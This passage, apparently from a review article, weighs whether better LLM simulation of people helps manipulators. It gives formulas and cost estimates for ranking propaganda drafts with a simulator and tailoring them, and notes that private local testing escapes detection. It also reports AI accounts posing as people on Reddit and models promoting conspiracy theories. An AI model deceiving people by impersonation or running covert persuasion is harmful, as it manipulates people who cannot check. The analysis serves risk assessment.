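| The post and past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| The post, a biography and past replies | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Before training, past replies were much more useful than a biography. With only a biography, the model's replies were almost five times as long as the real ones, because it had no examples of how people write on X. Schwager and colleagues therefore advise against relying on written descriptions alone.

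After training, information about the user made little difference. Training without it cut the distance from 0.615 to 0.418, and adding the user's biography and past replies cut it only slightly further, to 0.397. About nine tenths of the total improvement therefore came from learning how social media users reply in general, rather than how the particular user does.

In one example, someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user replied, "Story of my life," while the trained model wrote, "You should be grateful you have a job." Both replies sound like something a person might post, but the model got this user's attitude wrong.

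Results were worse in the other languages. Training barely changed the distance in German. In Luxembourgish, training made the length of the replies more realistic but moved their meaning further from that of the real ones (from 0.579 to 0.605 for Llama). Larger models may well do better, since these were small and probably saw little Luxembourgish text in their original training.

Schwager and colleagues warn that their methods could help people impersonate users or run networks of fake accounts. They are particularly concerned that the trained English model performed well with only 5 to 10 past replies, which anyone can copy from a public account. But the same model also did fairly well without any past replies, so much of that performance reflects a general ability to sound like a user. The researchers used only automatic measures and didn't test whether the replies would fool strangers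 or the user's friends.

The study *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared public figures' real answers on the BBC program *Question Time* with answers a model wrote in their names. A representative sample of 948 Britons rated the imitations as more authentic than the originals. No imitation can be more accurate than the speaker's own words, so the ratings must have measured how well the answers fitted the audience's expectations. Meeting those expectations may be enough for a manipulator addressing strangers, but anyone impersonating a person to their family or colleagues would have to get the details right.

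## Whether better simulation makes manipulation easier

A more faithful simulator helps some manipulators much more than others, because choosing messages, tailoring them and posing as a group member require different kinds of accuracy.

| Use | Accuracy it requires | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing messages | Ranking messages by their treatment effects | GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with real effects across 70 experiments, and less strongly within megastudies |
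| Tailoring messages | Predicting how a message's effect differs between groups | Personal data added 0.43 points in experiments with nearly 77,000 Britons |
| Posing as a group member | Seeming plausible to people who can't check | AI accounts with invented identities argued on Reddit for months without users raising the concern |

None of these uses requires the accurate percentages that a pollster wants. Li and Ji found that accuracy on survey answers does little to predict accuracy on treatment effects, so a research team could make a silicon sample much more accurate on survey answers without helping anybody choose propaganda.

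### Choosing the best-scored message

Suppose a campaign scores several drafts with a simulator and sends out the one with the highest score. Its expected gain over sending a random draft is

gain = r × s × m.

Here r is the correlation between predicted and true effects, s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, and m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, where n is the number of drafts. With ten drafts, the top score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so m is 1.54. Because the predictions are imperfect, the draft's true effect is only r times as far above the mean, in standard deviations. If s is 1 point, the gains in points are:

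| Drafts | m | Gain at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

With ten drafts, raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 adds about 0.46 points. If these are percentage points of support, that is 4,600 more supporters for every million people who take in the message. A campaign with the less accurate simulator could get the same result by scoring nearly 600 drafts instead of ten, and a language model can write those cheaply.

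The formula assumes that true and predicted effects follow a joint bell curve and that the drafts are independent. Drafts from one model may be too similar to be independent, as GPT-4's were in the study by Argyle and colleagues, and that similarity would also make s small. The formula also assumes that r stays the same among the highest scores. This becomes doubtful as the number of drafts grows, because some drafts will score well by exploiting the simulator's flaws. In one of the tasks set by Zhou and colleagues, 20% to 25% of outputs exploited the AI judge's flaws in this way.

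The value of r must also come from comparing messages within one experiment, and GPT-4's correlations were lower in the megastudies than the 0.85 it reached across experiments. Anthis and colleagues add that GPT-4's predictions correlated weakly with the results of field experiments, which test messages in everyday settings instead of in a survey. A manipulator's messages have to work in those settings, so an r of 0.3 or lower may well be more realistic than 0.6.

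### Tailoring and posing

For tailoring, s is the spread of the differences between a message's effect in each group and its average effect across groups. Suppose s is 0.3 points and ten messages are equally good on average. Choosing the message the simulator scores highest for each group then gains 0.14 points at r = 0.3 and 0.28 at r = 0.6. If groups respond alike, s is zero and tailoring gains nothing, even with a perfect simulator.

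These figures are a best case, because real messages also differ in overall quality, and a message that is good for everybody is often the best one for each group. Take two equally large groups, a spread of 1 point in overall effects and an unrelated spread of 0.3 points in group differences. Even with perfect predictions, tailoring would beat sending everyone the best general message by only

1.54 × (√(1² + 0.3²) − 1) = 0.07 points.

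Simulators are also worse at predicting how an intervention's effect differs between groups, such as men and women. Anthis and colleagues report that GPT-4's predictions of these demographic interaction effects correlated only weakly with the experimental results. Sampling error in the experiments explains part of this, but a manipulator's own tests would have the same problem, so the manipulator would find it hard to check the simulator's predictions.

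A fake account is more likely to be exposed when more people look at it closely. Suppose one reader in 1,000 would recognize the account as fake and expose it. An account with 50 readers would have a 5% chance of exposure, and one with 1,000 readers would have a 63% chance. If a better simulator cut the rate to one reader in 2,000, those chances would fall to 2.5% and 39%. The simulator's accuracy therefore matters more for a fake public figure than for an account that comments once in each thread.

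An impostor mostly needs to get style right, and Zhou and colleagues made models much better at imitating people's style. Training on records of human behavior brought the length of a model's replies in line with people's and more than halved its use of openers such as "I'd be happy to". The final model played the customer in 165 retail and airline service tasks. Its reactions to the service agent scored 93.2 for similarity to those of real customers, while real people scored 93.5. Some leading assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the worst at simulating customers' behavior.

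This is the clearest case of simulation research improving something an impostor could use. However, the measures compared texts and behavior and didn't test whether anyone mistook the model for a person. The Reddit accounts and Westwood's false survey respondents used ordinary commercial models, or versions of them, which were already good enough to pass for people.

### The argument that fidelity is inherently dual use

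A tool is dual use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give examples in which the same simulation, with the same accuracy, could serve either. A model of the crowd at a large event could reveal flaws in an evacuation plan, or show an attacker how to cause the most harm. A model of immigrant communities could help a government design better services, or help it find the harshest deportation strategy.

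Experiments on persuasion support part of this argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against them.

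Good and bad uses were partly separable. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Large changes in belief were also more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and later corrections could reverse the harm.

A simulator is harder to constrain in this way, because ranking messages requires no false claims. Any change to r that improves predictions for public health campaigns would also improve them for anti-vaccine campaigns. The dual-use argument is therefore sound when applied to choosing messages. It does not establish the size of the risk, which depends on what manipulators could do without a simulator.

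### What manipulators can already do

Anyone with some money can test drafts on real people, for example in an online survey. If σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, matching a simulator with correlation r takes

σ²r² / (s²(1 − r²))

people per draft. With σ at 25 points on a 100-point scale and s at 1 point, that is 62 people per draft for r = 0.3 and 352 for r = 0.6. Testing ten drafts would take about 620 or 3,520 people. Verasight's figures imply a price of about $4.50 per interview, so the two tests would cost about $2,800 and $15,800. According to Anthis and colleagues, simulating the data of most experiments cost tens of dollars in 2024.

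A national campaign or an intelligence agency can easily afford to test its drafts on people. If it has already tested them on 3,520 people, adding a simulator with r = 0.6 and unrelated errors raises the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.60 to 0.73, a gain of 0.20 points. Somebody who would otherwise pick a draft at random gains 0.92 points from the same simulator. The true gain is smaller, because few people pick entirely at random and groups of human forecasters predicted effects about as well as GPT-4 did, but simulation still mostly helps manipulators who are poor, isolated or short of time.

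Simulation also helps manipulators keep their tests secret. If they test a false rumor on real people, someone may report it, or an advertising platform may reject it. Testing on a simulated audience avoids both risks, and if the model runs on the manipulator's own computer, no company has a record of the test.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give two more reasons why AI persuasion might add little. Models may not improve on the most persuasive messages that people can write, and messages on both sides of an argument may cancel out. The first reason is weaker now that AI has beaten champion debaters, though in conversations rather than with single slogans. The second holds when both sides have similar tools. If two rival parties both raise r from 0.3 to 0.6, each gains 0.46 points and neither gets ahead. But it usually doesn't apply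 to a fraudster who targets pensioners, because no opponent is writing to the same people.

The most serious objection to the warnings is that large persuasive effects have so far appeared mainly in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that models persuade people very well in studies but finds no evidence that they do so outside them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion and considers current persuasive ability surprisingly hard to measure.

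Attention may explain much of the gap, since study participants are paid to read the message. If only 5% of recipients outside a study read it, the benefit of the better simulator falls from 0.46 points to about 0.02, or from 4,600 supporters per million recipients to 230.

A lack of evidence is less reassuring for covert manipulation, which succeeds only if nobody notices it. People have reportedly used AI for deception already, but the reports fit posing as someone else better than tailoring messages to an audience. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites reports that state-linked actors used AI to build false identities and get jobs in Western companies. It also mentions extremist recruitment and influence operations in many languages. None of this shows that the operators simulated a demographic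 group or that a more faithful simulation would have helped them, and a false job applicant needs a convincing CV more than opinions typical of a group.

Better simulation probably adds little risk of manipulation by well-funded campaigns or through tailored messages. The added risk is harder to dismiss for small groups that use simulation to choose among many messages.

### Harm from inaccurate simulation

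Bad simulations waste manipulators' effort, which would make them safer than good ones if only manipulators used them. But governments, charities and companies use them too, and their mistakes harm the people they misjudge.

Luo and colleagues object even to simulations that technical reviewers consider sound, because once a simulated result enters the official record, it looks like a neutral finding and later models may use it as an established baseline. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, a report on a platform for simulating societies, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that somebody could present simulated results as "evidence" for discriminatory policies. Lee and colleagues worry that simulation will replace real consultation with groups that are hard to reach. In their tests, simulated opinions could look plausible yet differ substantially from the real subgroup's.

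Luo and colleagues argue that no independent ground truth exists for the behavior of marginalized groups, because discriminatory policies shaped the historical data. That seems too strong for opinions, since a researcher can ask people today what they think. The argument is more convincing for a question such as how undocumented immigrants would respond to a new enforcement policy. Their past behavior reflects past fear of the authorities, and answering a survey honestly could be dangerous for them.

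Honest users and manipulators also need different things from a simulator. A city that wants to know how many disabled residents support a transit plan needs an accurate percentage, which current simulators often get wrong for subgroups. A manipulator may need only a ranking. Fixing subgroup estimates would therefore help the city and might not raise r at all, while leaving them inaccurate would not reliably stop the manipulator.

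### Finding harmful messages early

Defenders can use the selection formula too. Suppose a health agency has found 100 rumors about a vaccine and has time to answer ten. If the rumors' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the ten with the highest predicted harm will be on average 0.52 points more harmful than a random ten when predicted and true effects correlate at r = 0.3, and 1.04 points more harmful at r = 0.6. The published version of Ashokkumar and colleagues' study, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, tested this kind of prediction on anti-vaccine content, but as a test of misuse.

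Early warning is more useful if rebuttals work, and Costello and colleagues found that corrections could undo the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory. A defender who uses the same public simulator as the attacker may be able to guess which rumor the attacker will spread. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker has a private simulator or drafts the defender hasn't seen.

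The attacker still has an easier task than the agency. An attacker needs one message that works and can discard the rest, while the agency has to find the rumor, check it and reach the people who believed it. The agency should also consider how many people have seen each rumor, because one that lowers vaccination by 1 point among a million readers does more damage than one that lowers it by 5 points among ten thousand. Platforms often have these audience figures, but outside researchers may not.

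### Misuse warnings in simulation papers

Papers on simulation now often include a paragraph on misuse, but few offer evidence for it:

| Work | Misuse it warns of | Test of that misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | Political messages that seem to come from real people | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Impersonating people or groups, tailored manipulation, fake research participants | None |
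| Zhang and colleagues (SocioVerse2) | Optimizing misinformation campaigns | None on people |
| Lee and colleagues | Political microtargeting and opinion manipulation | None |
| Ye and colleagues | Optimizing persuasive messages | None |
| *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* | Picking out content that lowers vaccination intentions | GPT-4's predictions |

El and Zou, who trained models to please simulated voters and customers, also provide a tested case, though they showed only the sales pitches to people. The published GPT-4 study also included a survey of 460 social scientists about probable uses and risks. Their views can show which dangers experts take seriously, but not how often people misuse simulators.

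Ye and colleagues give the shortest warning, a single sentence about optimizing messages. Their method builds a simulated population for under $0.50 per task, and their paper lists testing marketing messages on synthetic audiences among the method's benefits. Testing a message in advance is much the same as optimizing it, so the warning applies to a use that the paper recommends.

Several of the warnings concern what a highly faithful simulator could do, but the simulators in the same papers often fall well short of that. SocioVerse2 had 300 simulated manufacturing firms predict a monthly index of American industry over 32 months that the language model had not seen in training. The average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming that the index would not change. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly more often than the market consensus, in 58.6% of cases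 against 51.7%, a difference of about two months. The index is hard to forecast, and the result is weak evidence about how well simulations predict responses to slogans, but it shows that a detailed simulation of a society can add almost nothing to a very simple guess.

Personas built from shopping or film records did poorly in Lee and colleagues' tests, so a manipulator who bought such records to simulate voters would also have mostly wasted the money.

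### Proposed safeguards

Developers can limit what they release. Lee and colleagues published their code but withheld individual users' records and the personas built from them, mainly to prevent others from identifying people. Zhou and colleagues released their model, training data and recipes, with a research license, guidance on discouraged uses, and a request that users label outputs as synthetic. A license may deter a company with lawyers, but it won't stop a covert operation, and developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Withholding one specialized simulator also does little to prevent manipulation as long as general open-weight models predict treatment effects well.

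Refusals by hosted models are a stronger barrier, as GPT-5.2's behavior in the conspiracy experiment shows. But they work best when a request is plainly harmful, and Bickley notes that a request to rank messages may not trigger them.

SocioVerse2 logs every model call with its prompt and output, and has the researcher confirm decisions such as the study's purpose and expected cost. This makes it easier for outsiders to check an honest study. It does much less to prevent manipulation, because the person running the study confirms each step. The software is open source, so a manipulator could also remove the logging. Audit records are more useful when someone else holds them, such as the company that hosts the model or an independent reviewer.

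Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulations in policy:

- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical results.
- The people concerned should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and be able to contest the results.
- Every important choice should have a named person or body behind it, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

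These rules address the harms of inaccurate simulation better than any of the technical measures. A community might notice, for example, that a model assumes everyone can take time off work to visit a benefits office. Luo and colleagues hope that even voluntary rules can work, because few people currently build or use such simulations for policy. But in their example of deportations, the government misuses the simulation, and a government with that aim would be very unlikely to follow voluntary rules. The rules would have to be legally binding, and even then they wouldn't cover private propagandists.

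Digital twins also raise a problem of consent, because a twin represents one identifiable person. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) describes an imaginary patient, Diego, whose clinic builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. The clinic tests treatments on the model, and Diego never interacts with it. An insurer might later want to use the model to predict whether he will take his medicine. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that this use would require new consent and a new review, and that Diego should be able to learn about the simulations, correct the model and have it retired.

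A manipulator could use a person's digital twin to rehearse a conversation with them, and *Cognitive Digital Twins* lists vulnerability to persuasion as something a twin might model. Current twins are probably not accurate enough for this to be very effective, but an inaccurate twin can still harm the person it models, for instance if an employer believes it.

Data for building twins is already plentiful. SocioVerse2 draws on 10.1 million real profiles from X and the Chinese platform RedNote, which a language model has labeled with characteristics such as age and gender. SocioVerse2 removes identifying details, restricts access to the profiles and follows the networks' terms of service. But accepting those terms does not necessarily mean that users agreed to be simulated for research. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that detailed combinations of characteristics could reveal a person's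 identity.

Consent rules would be most useful against companies and institutions that hold detailed personal records, because regulators can inspect them and people can demand deletion. The rules would do much less to limit simulations of groups. Bonagiri and colleagues would extend their safeguards to a model of "patients like Diego" if a clinic used it to make decisions about him. But a campaign that simulates all men Diego's age makes no claim about him in particular, and could build the simulation from other people's answers even if he refused to take part.
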